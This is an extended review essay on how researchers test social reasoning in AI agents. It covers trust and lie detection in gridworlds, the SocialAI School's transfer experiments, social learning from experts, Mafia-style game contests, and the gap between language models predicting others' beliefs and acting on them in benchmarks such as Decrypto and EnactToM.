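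Asking a guide the same question twice would more plausibly count as detection, since the agent would work out for itself whom to distrust. Neither version reports whether any agent did this. A simple control would be to remove the wizard after training. An agent that only follows the wizard's advice would fall to about 50% if it then asked a guide at random, while one that compares answers would keep most of its score.

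Even then, an agent that catches the contradiction has learned only that the guide is unreliable, since a confused guide, or one who names doors at random, would also contradict itself. Looking for contradictions would not expose a consistent liar, and people who lie usually try to be consistent. The liar in TalkItOut is therefore easier to expose than many real liars.

### How children judge informants

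Psychologists have studied the same problem in young children, and their experiments separate several abilities that TalkItOut combines. Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004), in *Trust in Testimony*, introduced three- and four-year-olds to two people, one who named familiar objects correctly and one who named them incorrectly. The children could then learn the names of unfamiliar objects from the same two people. Children who had consistently identified which person was right or wrong trusted the accurate one, while the others trusted both about equally.

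This design works because the objects are familiar. A child who hears someone call a ball a shoe already knows the right word and can check the claim before relying on that person for anything new. In TalkItOut, by contrast, the agent can't check a direction without risking the whole episode, and the next episode may give the same name to a guide of the other kind, so no guide acquires a track record. Having each guide first describe an object that the agent can see could provide one.

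But a poor track record doesn't make someone a liar, because the person who gets the names wrong might be ignorant or joking. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, looked at how children use information about a speaker's character and intentions. They carried out three studies with children of preschool age:

- In the first, children as young as three preferred to believe a kind speaker over a mean one.
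- In the second, the researchers described a speaker as a liar. Only from about the age of four did children understand that what the speaker said was false.
- In the third, the children learned only that the speaker intended to deceive. The ability to recognise a lie from this emerged at around four and continued to improve over the next two years.

Mascaro and Sperber conclude that these three parts of vigilance are distinct and develop at different times. A child can prefer the nicer informant without understanding that the other one's statements are false. To use the wizard's advice in TalkItOut, an agent needs only the first part, because it has to choose the recommended guide but never has to infer anything from a statement it knows is a lie. The two-door room would test the second part, because the agent has to reverse the guide's answer.

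A gridworld test of the third part would have to give the guide a reason to lie. For example, a guide could receive a coin whenever the agent leaves by the wrong door, and the agent could see a coin box beside any guide paid this way. After training, the designer could move the box to a guide who has been honest so far in the same episode. An agent that relies on track records would keep trusting this guide, while one that considers motives would become suspicious. But a suspicious agent might only have learned that coin boxes go with false directions, so the designer would need to show the motive in a new way at test time, for example with a guide who wants to keep the agent in the room for company.

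### Cues that nobody meant for the agent

In the SocialAI School, Kovač and colleagues tested something close to selective trust with a single partner. The room contains two objects of the same type, such as two boxes, one of which gives access to an apple. Once the agent has made eye contact, the partner says the colour of the correct object. In the harder version, the partner also names one of the two colours at random before eye contact. The agent should ignore this first cue and act on the second.

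The experiment concerns joint attention, in which two parties attend to the same thing and each knows the other is doing so. Kovač and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent could tell a remark meant for it from one the partner would have made anyway. The same partner is unhelpful at first and reliable later, so the agent does not have to choose whom to believe, as it does in TalkItOut.

The agent failed to master this version. A similar agent trained without the random cues reached 95.9% in its training environments, so the agents could evidently learn to connect a colour word with an object. The researchers, who ran eight agents per condition, think the random cue was too misleading because it matches the correct cue half of the time.

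Before eye contact, the partner names the right colour half of the time. With two objects, a guess would be right just as often, so the partner is giving no information rather than lying. If the partner always named the wrong colour before eye contact, the agent could open the other box straight away. The random version is a useful test of whether an agent can ignore noise and wait, but it doesn't involve any intent to deceive.

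The exploration bonus may have caused trouble here too. These agents received extra reward for hearing different words. Without the random cue, an agent has to make eye contact before it hears any colour, so the bonus encourages eye contact. With the random cue, it hears a colour anyway, and half of the time this is the colour the partner will repeat after eye contact, so the agent gets little or no extra reward for making contact. Researchers could check this by also running the agents with a bonus for eye contact itself. If the agents made contact reliably and still acted on the first colour they heard, they would be failing at the part of the task the researchers wanted to study.

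### Hidden Agenda

In a game with a hidden opponent, nobody reliably tells the players whom to trust. Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2022) introduced a game of this type for trained agents, Hidden Agenda, which later became one of the Melting Pot worlds. Most of the players are crewmates, who collect fuel and deliver it to a particular place. An impostor among them can freeze them with a beam. The players periodically vote on whom to remove, and they can see how the others are voting.

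The agents learned several strategies, including staying close to a partner and voting against suspects. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can produce useful behaviour towards opponents whose loyalties are hidden, but it is weak evidence about lie detection because the players don't talk. The nearest thing to a lie is a vote, as when an impostor votes against an innocent crewmate and others join in.

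A crewmate may also vote correctly because it saw somebody fire the beam. And crewmates can win without finding the impostor if they deliver enough fuel. The average reward that Melting Pot records combines all of these cases. To learn whether agents resist false accusations, a researcher would have to compare how often crewmates who had seen no attack follow an impostor's vote with how often they follow another crewmate's.

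### Secret Mafia

Agents built on language models can play such games in words. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with four games and 944 agents from 76 teams. One of the games, Secret Mafia, has six players. Two are Mafia and know each other. The other four are two ordinary villagers, a doctor, who can protect a player at night, and a detective, who can investigate one. Each night the Mafia choose a victim, and each day the survivors talk and vote to remove a suspect. The village wins if it removes both Mafia members, and the Mafia win once they are at least half of the survivors.

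The Mafia have a large advantage. After the first night, if the doctor has not saved the victim, two of the five survivors are Mafia. If the village votes out an innocent player, it has lost. If it votes out a Mafia member, it loses another player overnight and has to find the second among three survivors. If every vote removed a survivor at random, the village would win

$$\frac{2}{5} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{2}{15} \approx 13\%$$

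of such games. One team, RLGaming, reported that its agents won 16% of their games on the village side before it improved them, so they may have been doing little better than chance. The final system won 60% on that side. On the Mafia side, its versions won 88–96% throughout. Another team, Phoebus, reported a rise from 8.3% to 75% for the village after it split its agent into one part that estimates everyone's role and another that decides what to do.

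Better judgement about who is lying probably contributed to these large gains, but the teams also changed other things. RLGaming's first improvement was a program that tracks the phase of the game, who is still alive and which moves are legal. It raised the agent's overall win rate from 52% to 62%, about as much as either of the later improvements. The last improvement was a set of rules drawn from games the agent had won, such as voting with the majority in early rounds to gain credibility. A villager who follows this rule may win more often without being better at spotting a lie.

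Even a villager who knows who the Mafia are can lose, since the others have to be persuaded. Phoebus added a component that chooses a tone of voice, because correct but robotic arguments failed to convince other players. The detective's findings are a further difficulty, because a village that wins by believing the detective has done roughly what an agent in TalkItOut does when it obeys the wizard, although a Mafia member may falsely claim to be the detective.

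The village can also win without detecting any deception if the Mafia players give themselves away or avoid lying. Some agents let their private reasoning slip into their public messages and revealed which side they were on, and several teams found that their models were reluctant to tell an outright lie. Teams could stop the leaks by keeping private reasoning separate from public messages. A village win after that change is better evidence of lie detection than a win before it.

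The contest rankings have an even more basic problem. The *MINDGAMES* organisers conclude that the Secret Mafia rankings mainly show which agents survived their opponents' errors. In the division for small models, the top agent's opponents made at least one invalid move in 129 of its 130 final-round games, and in 61 of them the error was fatal. The top agent made such errors in only four. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with eight to twelve for a full game. The organisers have since released a fixed set of more reliable opponents for testing new agents, and they recommend reporting results separately for each role.

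The agents in the contest relied on 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B, so their win rates are a poor guide to what current models can do. The recorded games are still useful because they include each player's role, messages and votes. A researcher could start with the games without invalid moves and look at how villagers vote on the first day. If a player was killed on the first night, each villager has four possible suspects, two of whom are Mafia, so random votes would hit a Mafia member half the time. Comparing games in which a Mafia member claims to be the detective with games in which the real detective makes the claim would be especially informative. If villagers followed both claims equally often, recognising that lie would have contributed little to their wins.

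## Does a social skill learned in one setting carry over to another?

Suppose an agent has learned to open whichever box its partner points to, and chooses correctly in 95% of rooms. By a lenient standard, it understands pointing because it reliably responds correctly to the gesture. A strict standard also requires it to follow the gesture to things that nobody pointed at during training. Most of the 2021 SocialAI scores use the lenient standard, with test rooms of the same kinds as the training rooms. Standoff and Melting Pot are stricter, since they test agents on new sequences of events or with new partners.

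Communication skill is mostly the ability to handle new cases. Kovač and colleagues give the example of the word "red", which can mean "open the red box" in one room and "push the marble towards the red generator" in another. An agent that has learned a separate response for each kind of object could score 95% and still fail to understand its partner when the partner refers to something else. Some leniency may be reasonable, because every skill has limits and an agent can fail in a new setting for reasons unrelated to its partner, such as not knowing how a door works.

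A fair transfer test therefore changes what the partner refers to, but the agent has had a chance to learn everything else the test requires. Kovač and colleagues designed the SocialAI School to make such tests easy to build.

### One room from the parameter tree

In the School, an experimenter describes a whole family of rooms as a tree with two kinds of node. A parameter node is a question about the room, such as what objects it contains, and the program picks one of the available answers. Each answer is a value node, which may raise further questions, and the program has to settle all of them. It draws a new room this way at the start of every episode. One draw might go as follows:

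1. The program first picks the type of environment. The agent may have to seek information, collaborate, or eat an apple while an adversary isn't looking. The program picks information seeking, which raises the remaining questions.
2. The problem can involve boxes, switches, levers, doors, generators or a marble. The program picks boxes.
3. There can be one object or two. The program picks two, so one box is a distractor.
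4. The agent may have to introduce itself by making eye contact, by saying "Help, please", by doing both, or not at all. The program picks eye contact.
5. The partner can fetch the apple itself or give a cue. The program picks a cue.
6. The cue can be pointing, naming a colour, saying how close the agent is, or a demonstration. The program picks pointing.

The agent is in a room with two boxes and a partner, who turns towards the agent and waits for it to look back. The partner then walks to a spot where it can point at only one of the boxes. If the agent opens that box, an apple appears. If it opens the other, both boxes lock for the rest of the episode.

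If an experimenter fixes the answer to every question except the second, the gesture stays the same across rooms and the objects vary. The School also has a version of each of these tasks without a partner. In information-seeking rooms, this version contains one object and no distractor. In collaborative rooms, the partner's share of the work is already done when the task starts. Experimenters can use these versions to teach an agent how an object works without teaching it anything about partners.

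### Pointing at a door

The School's main transfer test follows a 2005 experiment in which 14-month-old children found a hidden toy by going to the box that an adult pointed at. Kovač and colleagues trained a PPO agent with a pointing partner on five of the six problems. On the sixth problem, which uses doors, the agent practised only the version with one door and no partner. Kovač and colleagues then tested the agent in rooms with two doors and a partner who pointed to the correct one.

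Over eight training runs, the agent succeeded in 95.2% of training rooms and 45.2% of new ones, where guessing would succeed about half the time. It had evidently learned how doors work, since an agent that couldn't use them would have scored close to zero, but it had not learned to choose between them by following the gesture. Kovač and colleagues conclude that the agent could interpret pointing in familiar contexts but not in new ones.

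However, the training may have made the test harder than it looks. Doors were the only problem that the agent practised alone, so it could have learned that in rooms like these there is nobody to consult and it should go straight to the door. This habit would produce a score near 50% even if the agent would otherwise have followed the gesture. Training the agent on partnerless versions of all six problems would test this explanation, because doors would no longer stand out. It would also help to know how often the agent made eye contact in the test rooms, because the partner points only after eye contact and the agent may rarely have seen the gesture.

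Spoken cues produced the same pattern. An agent that had mastered colour words in the five training problems could not use them to choose between doors. Another agent was trained with the words "Cold", "Medium", "Warm" and "Hot", which told it how close it was to the right object, and it could not use those words to choose between doors either. It averaged 71.4% in training, but two of its eight runs had fallen to zero, so the other six must have averaged about 95%. Both experiments used the same mixture of training rooms as the pointing experiment, so they have the same weakness.

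The best argument for the strict standard is Kovač and colleagues' imitation experiment. The partner uses the only object in the room, eats the apple and resets everything. The agent must then use the object in the same way, by toggling or pushing it, and a mistake locks the object. This time the agent had never encountered the test object, a door, so it could learn what to do only from the demonstration.

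The researchers tried three sizes of exploration bonus. With the smallest, the agent solved the training rooms perfectly while ignoring its partner, because it could learn by trial and error how each of the five objects worked. With the largest, it made eye contact reliably but did badly even in training. None of the three agents could use the door. By the lenient standard, the agent with the smallest bonus would count as an excellent imitator, although it had learned nothing from its partner. A designer could prevent this by randomly changing which action works on which object from one episode to the next, so that the agent would have to watch its partner rather than memorise the objects.

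### Swapping roles

A skill can also carry over from one side of an interaction to the other. In a 2012 experiment by Fletcher and colleagues, one participant pushed a ball into an apparatus and another redirected it with a finger, which earned both a reward. Children who had already played one role mastered the other in fewer trials than beginners, but apes did not. This suggests the children had learned something about their partner's job while doing their own.

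The School's version is a task called MarblePass. A fence divides the room, and the participant in role A pushes a marble to the right side. The participant in role B then pushes it into a generator, and an apple appears on each side of the fence. Kovač and colleagues trained agents in role B and measured how quickly they then learned role A.

Fletcher and colleagues used complete beginners for comparison, but that would not work here because an agent starts with no knowledge at all. Training in role B also teaches it to move around, push marbles and expect apples from generators, so it would learn role A faster than a beginner even if it had ignored its partner. The control agents therefore practised MarblePass alone, with the marble already on the right-hand side, and learned how everything in the room works without taking part in the joint activity. The earlier Help experiment had no control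 of this kind.

| Condition | Training on MarblePass | Other training |
|---|---|---|
| Single, experimental | Role B with a partner | None |
| Single, control | Alone | None |
| Group, experimental | Role B with a partner | Both roles in six other joint tasks |
| Group, control | Alone | Both roles in six other joint tasks |

In the single conditions, the control agent learned role A slightly faster. Kovač and colleagues think this is because an agent in role B learns to wait for its partner, whereas role A requires it to push the marble straight away, as it does when alone. The group conditions showed no significant difference. The researchers conclude that the agents learned nothing useful about their partner's role, even after playing both roles in many other tasks.

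This is much better evidence than the Help result, because unfamiliar objects can't explain it. But an agent may have learned a little about role A by watching its partner, then lost that advantage by hesitating at the start because it had learned to wait. A task that lets both participants act from the start would avoid this problem. The group comparison is also limited, because both agents had practised swapping roles in six other tasks. If that practice gave them a general ability to take over a partner's role, it would have helped both, and the comparison would show no difference.

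### Practice in easier rooms

Many of the 2021 agents never learned a social skill that they could carry over to another setting. Kovač and colleagues used the "Help, please" task to test whether easier practice, a form of scaffolding, would help a PPO agent without an exploration bonus. In the target rooms, the partner waited for the full introduction, with eye contact, before saying how close the agent was to the right object. An agent is unlikely to discover this introduction by chance, because only one of its 64 utterances works and picking an object at random succeeds half of the time.

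One group of agents first practised with all four kinds of introduction, one of which was no introduction. A second group also practised in rooms where the partner fetched the apple, so in the easiest rooms the agent only had to walk over and eat it. (Kovač and colleagues count 18 and 36 kinds of practice room, but six problems and four introductions make 24, and two kinds of help make 48.) Once an agent reached a set success rate, it trained only in the target rooms. Both groups solved these rooms, the second group faster. Agents that trained only in the target rooms from the start did not.

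An exploration bonus also gets agents through the same introduction. Neither remedy gives an agent any information about partners or minds, so earlier failures at long introductions, as in DiverseExit, don't necessarily show a lack of social ability.

Both successes meet only the lenient standard, because Kovač and colleagues tested these agents on the problems they had trained on. The pointing agent, which had an exploration bonus, met the lenient standard by learning its training tasks very well, but it failed the stricter one because it still guessed between the doors.

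### GPT-4 in 2023

Language models have already learned a lot about what people mean, so they might transfer social skills better. In 2023, Kovač and colleagues tested six of them by translating the rooms into text, with lines such as "Right in front of you there is a red apple". The prompt contained a few worked examples and the last three steps of the current episode, and the model chose whether to turn left, turn right, move forward or use an object.

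In the social test, one of two boxes contains an apple, and the partner names the colour of that box. GPT-4 succeeded in 15 of 20 episodes (75%), while the other five models scored 0–25% and an agent taking random actions scored 5%. To test transfer, the researchers replaced the worked examples with ones in which the partner referred to other objects, such as levers, and boxes appeared only in rooms without a partner. GPT-4 then succeeded in 11 of 20 episodes (55%), which the researchers interpret as choosing between the boxes at random.

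Twenty episodes are very few. If GPT-4 had always opened a box but chosen blindly, its chance of at least 15 successes would have been

$$P(X \geq 15) = \sum_{k=15}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{21{,}700}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 2\%$$

so the 75% is reasonable evidence that the model used what its partner told it. The same calculation gives a 41% chance of at least 11 successes, so the 55% is no evidence that it used the cue in the new context. It is hardly evidence that it didn't, either. A 95% confidence interval for 11 successes in 20 runs from about 32% to 77%, which includes both guessing and the 75% that GPT-4 scored before.

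The success rate also doesn't distinguish between opening the wrong box and failing to reach the right one within the 15-step limit. If GPT-4 ran out of steps in all nine of its failures, then it followed its partner's cue every time it opened a box. Counting the episodes in which it opened the wrong box would show how often each kind of failure happened, without new experiments.

There seem to be no published results for newer language models in these environments, although *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) cites the School as a framework for studying them. The 2023 scores are very weak evidence about current models. The researchers let GPT-4 generate only three tokens (short pieces of text) per step, which left it no room to reason, and they describe the trial as a demonstration that needs more detailed follow-up. Models in 2026 can write programs that cooperate with strangers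 in Overcooked V2, a much harder problem than finding a box of a named colour. The closest recent test is probably *SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which is built around a game like Among Us. It measures planning, carrying out tasks and social reasoning in a shared world, but not whether a model can apply a familiar cue to a new object.

### Learning from experts

Some agents that learned only by reinforcement have done much better in new settings. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) placed a novice in a gridworld with skilled agents that pursued their own rewards and had no reason to teach. Each agent has to visit three identical-looking goal tiles repeatedly in the right order. It earns 1 point for the first tile and for each correct tile after that, and loses 1.5 for a wrong one. The order and the positions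 change every episode. Agents turn from red to blue as they collect rewards, so a novice can see which ones are doing well.

Ordinary PPO agents learned nothing from these experts. In every run, they went to one tile, took the single point and stopped. Ndousse and colleagues explain why an expert can be useless to a novice that never gets rewarded. Methods like PPO adjust the policy in roughly this direction:

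$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R_t$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of the action that the agent took at step $t$, and $R_t$ is the reward that followed. If a novice watches an expert unlock a door but earns nothing in that episode, every $R_t$ is zero. The sum is therefore zero, and the novice's policy doesn't change even though it saw how to unlock the door.

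The remedy was to train the agent's network to also predict what the agent would see next, correcting it whenever the prediction was wrong. An expert's movements are part of what the agent sees, so the network has to learn to anticipate them even when there is no reward. With this addition, most runs ended with novices that outscored the experts, though other runs failed completely. The successful novices waited while an expert found the right order and took the penalties for its mistakes, then followed it.

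Ndousse and colleagues then moved the successful agents, without further training, to a world with four goals and to two larger worlds, one of them a maze, in which walls hid a single goal. Each new world had its own experts. The transferred agents did better than both agents trained alone and agents trained to copy the original experts' actions. In the four-goal world and the maze, they also beat the original experts. Those experts lost points in the four-goal world by repeatedly visiting tiles in the wrong order.

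Learning from experts also made the agents dependent on them. After about 500,000 episodes, one agent had largely stopped exploring when no expert was around. Switching to a mixture of 75% solo and 25% social episodes fixed the problem, and the agent then did better alone than agents that had only trained alone.

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, moved the same game to a 3D world with hills and obstacles. They also wanted agents to remember what they had seen after the expert left, so during training the expert disappeared and reappeared at random. The score they used is

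$$CT = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{A_{full} - A_{solo}}{E} + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{A_{half} - A_{solo}}{E}$$

where $E$ is the expert's score and the other terms are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, absent throughout, or present for the first half only. An agent that ignores the expert gets about 0. One that follows perfectly but forgets at once gets $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} = 0.75$, and one that follows and remembers gets about 1.

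*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the preprint of this work, reports that the agent scored 0.85 on four-goal tasks it had not trained on, with recorded human play as the demonstration. In training, the demonstrations came only from scripted experts.

An agent might behave differently just because a partner is present, whatever the partner does. To rule this out, Bhoopchand and colleagues used a control from research on animal imitation. In each task, the agent can go round the goals in either direction equally well, but the expert demonstrates only one. In 1,000 trials, every lap the agent completed went in the demonstrated direction, which is very strong evidence that it got its information from the expert.

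The agent also copied experts that were wrong. When the expert went round in the wrong order, the agent followed and kept to that order after the expert had left, even though it was losing points. Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute this to training with experts that were almost always right, and suggest including unreliable experts in training.

### Why following transferred and pointing didn't

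The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because they use different kinds of new setting. The agents that followed experts faced new maps, but they still had to respond to the expert in the same way, and following it was nearly always right. The pointing agent had to connect a familiar gesture with an object that it had only used alone.

The training also differed in how much it rewarded paying attention to others. In the goal-order games, the correct order changes every episode and mistakes are heavily penalised, so an agent can't memorise the answer and gains a lot by watching. The School's imitation rooms had five objects to learn, and each always worked the same way. Variety also mattered in Bhoopchand and colleagues' world, where agents learned to use experts in difficult terrain much better when the range of training worlds widened gradually, in step with the agent's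 progress. The School's agents might therefore transfer better if they trained with fifty kinds of object instead of five, but nobody seems to have tried this.

More variety may not be enough in a more complex environment. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) tested the 2021 prediction method in a game like Minecraft, where agents gather materials, make tools and fight monsters to complete up to 22 achievements. Agents that trained beside experts did no better than agents that couldn't see the experts. The transmission score was −0.056 without the prediction method and −0.010 with it, both within the margin of error of zero.

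Ye and colleagues conclude that existing methods don't let agents benefit from experts in this game. But their agents had little to gain. Those that couldn't see the experts averaged 15.44 achievements, and the experts themselves averaged 15.84. An agent that matched the experts in both conditions would have had a transmission score of only

$$\frac{15.84 - 15.44}{15.84} \approx 0.025$$

which is well below the reported uncertainty of about 0.08. To show whether agents can learn from others in this game, the experts would have to be much better than an agent can become alone.

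The game also shows that agents can benefit from the presence of others without learning from them. Agents in groups without experts were more likely than an agent training alone to reach some of the harder achievements. Ye and colleagues attribute this to shared tools. When an agent used a crafting table, another agent had built it more than 90% of the time.

An agent may carry a skill over to a new setting without having worked out what its partner wants or believes. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) describes simulated learners that watch an expert search for rewards without trying to infer its goals or beliefs. Their representations of the environment still became more like the expert's, especially if they learned a model of how the environment works, and this helped them with new reward layouts and starting positions.

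An expert whose goal differs from the learner's would make a harder test. Suppose the expert collects only blue fruit and the learner needs red. Following the expert to its fruit would earn the learner nothing, but a learner that inferred the expert's goal could still use its route to find the orchard. If the expert passed a red fruit, the learner should not infer that red fruit is worthless. Ndousse and colleagues list experts with different goals as future work, because the experts in their study always had the same goal as the novice.

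## Answering questions about other minds or acting on them

A learner that follows an expert to the wrong fruit may have misread the expert's goal, or it may have understood the goal and followed anyway. It is hard to tell which with a gridworld agent, because its movements are the only evidence. With a language model, researchers can also ask what the expert wants. For example, GPT-4's failures in the SocialAI School would have been easier to interpret if someone had asked it which box its partner meant.

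At first, most tests of theory of mind in language models consisted only of questions about other minds. That was reasonable while people used the models mainly to produce text. Once developers began using them to build agents that work with users and with one another, it became important to know whether a model that correctly describes a partner's beliefs also takes them into account when it acts.

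### Predicting rock without playing paper

The usual terms for these two abilities come from *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024). In its experiment, language models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. If that move is rock, a sensible player soon switches to paper. The first models tested learned to predict rock almost every time, but kept choosing among the three moves about equally often.

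Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict others literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to them functional theory of mind. In their experiments, the literal score is the share of the partner's moves that the model predicts correctly, although their definition also covers predictions about beliefs, intentions and emotions. The functional score is the regret over $T$ rounds,

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r^*_t - r_t)$$

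where $r_t$ is the reward the model earns in round $t$ and $r^*_t$ is what the best response to this particular partner would earn. A win is worth 1 point and a loss costs 1. Against an opponent that always plays rock, the best response earns 1 point per round and random play averages 0, so random play has a regret of 1 per round.

| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
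|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama 2 hardly did better than random play, although acting on its own predictions would have brought it close to a perfect score. The DeepSeek model, which reasons at length before it answers, instead played much better than it predicted. It was less reliable against partners that reacted to its moves. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with such a partner, it predicted 88.9% of moves correctly but still had very high regret. At least in these models, predicting well does not guarantee playing well, or the reverse. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this difference the "Knowing-Doing Gap".

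### What each kind of test is good for

Questions are enough when a person will make the decision, as Riemer and colleagues accept. Someone who asks an assistant whether a colleague is likely to take offence needs a good prediction, not an agent that can deal with the colleague. Questions can also help to diagnose a failure. If an agent keeps cleaning the river while its partner free rides, questions can help show whether the agent knows what its partner is doing.

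Psychologists can usually assume that people will act on the understanding they show when answering questions. If a child says that Sally will look in the basket, we expect the child to use that understanding when looking for Sally. Llama 2's play shows that this assumption is unsafe for language models, which is one reason to test their actions. Another is that an action test doesn't require the agent to represent its partner's mind explicitly, so it suits a developer who only wants an agent that adapts.

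This last advantage also creates a problem. Total reward differs from regret only by a constant, so Melting Pot's average reward is nearly a functional measure, but an agent can sometimes earn a high reward while ignoring everyone else. Riemer and colleagues suggest checking how much a task depends on the partner by taking the best response to one partner, playing it against a randomly drawn partner, and measuring the regret. In rock, paper, scissors with three opponents that each always play a different move, the best response to rock is paper. Its regret is 0 against rock, 1 against paper and 2 against scissors, for an average of 1 per round, the same as random play. If one behaviour worked best with every partner, the average would be 0, and a good score would not be evidence that the agent adapts to others.

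Some questions fall between reporting a belief and acting on it. In SimpleToM, a set of short stories, a shopper might unknowingly carry a carton of sour milk to the till. The model answers questions about whether the shopper knows about the milk, what the shopper will do next, and whether that behaviour is reasonable. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the questions about mental states correctly but only 28.9% of those about behaviour. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The model therefore chose the wrong behaviour systematically, perhaps because it predicted what characters would do from what the reader knows.

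Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised the score on behaviour to 63.2%. Much of the failure therefore came from not using information that the model could report, although 63.2% is still not far above guessing. Saxena and colleagues call predicting behaviour "applied" theory of mind, but under Riemer and colleagues' definition it is still literal, because the model only answers questions. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small model, often chose the wrong action in a simulated setting, with no significant difference between tasks about a person's beliefs and tasks about beliefs about beliefs.

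### Decrypto

Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025) wanted a game in which almost all the difficulty would come from the other players, so *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* uses a board game that needs no map, arithmetic or tools. Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords that Eve cannot see. Each turn, Alice receives a secret code of three different digits from 1 to 4 and gives a public hint for the keyword matching each digit. If the keywords are star, jazz, thunder and plane, and the code is 2-3-4, she might say "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and Eve each guess the code, and then everyone sees it.

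Eve now knows that the third keyword is related to Zeus, so "lightning" would be a risky hint later. Alice and Bob lose if Bob guesses wrong twice or Eve guesses right twice, and they win if they survive eight turns. Alice therefore has to think about what each listener knows.

The researchers also rebuilt two experiments from psychology inside the game. In the first, from 1988, a child discovers that a Smarties box contains pencils, and has to say what she thought was inside before it was opened and what another child would think. In the game, Eve learns the real keywords and has to say what she thought they were, or what a second interceptor would think. Under the lenient rule, any answer other than the real keywords is correct, and most models did well. Under the strict rule, the answer has to match the guess the model gives when asked for the keywords directly, and no model scored above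 10%.

The strict rule is harder to pass than the original experiment. Lupu and colleagues asked for the guess and the recollection in separate prompts, so a model had to recall a guess that it had never made in that conversation. A child in the Smarties experiment only has to remember the word "Smarties". A model may therefore score low under the strict rule because it can't reproduce four particular words, even if it understands that its beliefs have changed.

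The second experiment gives stronger evidence. After choosing her hints, Alice has to predict Eve's guess. On the first turn Eve has no information about the keywords, so she has a 1 in 24 chance of guessing the code. Every model except Llama 3.1-70B, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1, predicted that Eve would guess correctly on nearly every turn, including the first. Eve's actual success rate over all turns was about 52%. Stressing in the prompt that Eve did not know the keywords did not help. The models also failed to act on their own predictions, since an Alice who expects Eve to guess the code from her hints should choose different ones.

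Results for whole games are harder to interpret. Pairs of people won four of ten games against an Eve played by Llama 3.1-70B. When Lupu and colleagues replayed the games with a model as Bob, Claude 3.7 won 17% and GPT-4o 3%. But the human Alice had chosen her hints for a human Bob and could not adjust them for the model. Simple programs that match words by similarity also did better than the language models when they played with each other, as long as Alice and Bob used similar word lists and kept to fairly obvious hints. These programs do not represent anyone's beliefs, so winning games with a compatible partner is weak evidence of theory of mind.

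### EnactToM and the hidden cabinet

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes 300 tasks in simulated 3D houses, where two or more agents send messages, carry objects, and open or close furniture. Each agent has private information, and the tasks limit which rooms agents can enter and how many messages they can send. In half of the tasks, agents also have private goals.

An AI coding agent writes the tasks, and several checks filter them. The goals use an operator $K$, so that $K_a(K_b(\phi))$ means that agent $a$ knows that agent $b$ knows fact $\phi$. A task's depth is the number of nested operators, up to three. To show that a task is solvable, a planning program looks for a sequence of movements, observations and messages that achieves the whole goal. The task then stays in the benchmark only if the agents can complete it in a trial with everyone's secrets revealed. Without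 this trial, 51% of the tasks would have been physically unsolvable.

One cooperative task, with a depth of three, involves putting a picture frame on the right cabinet:

- **Agent 0** knows that the frame belongs on cabinet 43 in the kitchen, but cannot enter the kitchen.
- **Agent 1** knows that the frame is on a stool in the closet, but cannot enter the closet.
- **Agent 2** knows neither fact but can reach both rooms.

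Agent 0 should tell a partner about cabinet 43 immediately, but in the published run it spent the first turns looking for objects and moving between rooms. On turn 5, agent 1 guessed that the target was cabinet 40 and told agent 2 to take the frame there. Agent 2 did so on turn 10 and reported back, and agent 1 replied that all goals were complete. Agent 0 first mentioned cabinet 43 on turn 16, when the episode was nearly over.

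Suppose someone now asks agent 2 where agent 1 thinks the frame is. "On cabinet 40" is correct, and agent 2 can easily give this answer because it told agent 1 so itself. The answer would count as a success in literal theory of mind, but the frame is still on the wrong cabinet. Similarly, agent 0 could have said at any time before turn 16 that it had not told agent 2 about cabinet 43. Knowing this would have helped only if it had led agent 0 to send the message. (Juneja and colleagues don't give the agents' actual answers for this run.)

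The example also shows a weakness in the depth labels. The benchmark scores actions by whether the house ends up in the right state, and uses the $K$ operators only to generate belief questions. The frame could have reached cabinet 43 after one agent noticed that its partner lacked a fact and sent a single message. The label of three therefore describes the hardest belief in the goal, not necessarily the reasoning that the physical task requires.

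### The gap between the two EnactToM scores

Juneja and colleagues ran each task three times with seven models. The table shows average success rates for the four models with complete runs.

| Model | Standard tasks | Standard belief questions | Hard tasks | Hard belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
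| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

On the hard tasks, the seven models averaged 45.0% on the belief questions, and none completed any task in all three runs. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often state what their partners know but can't reliably use it.

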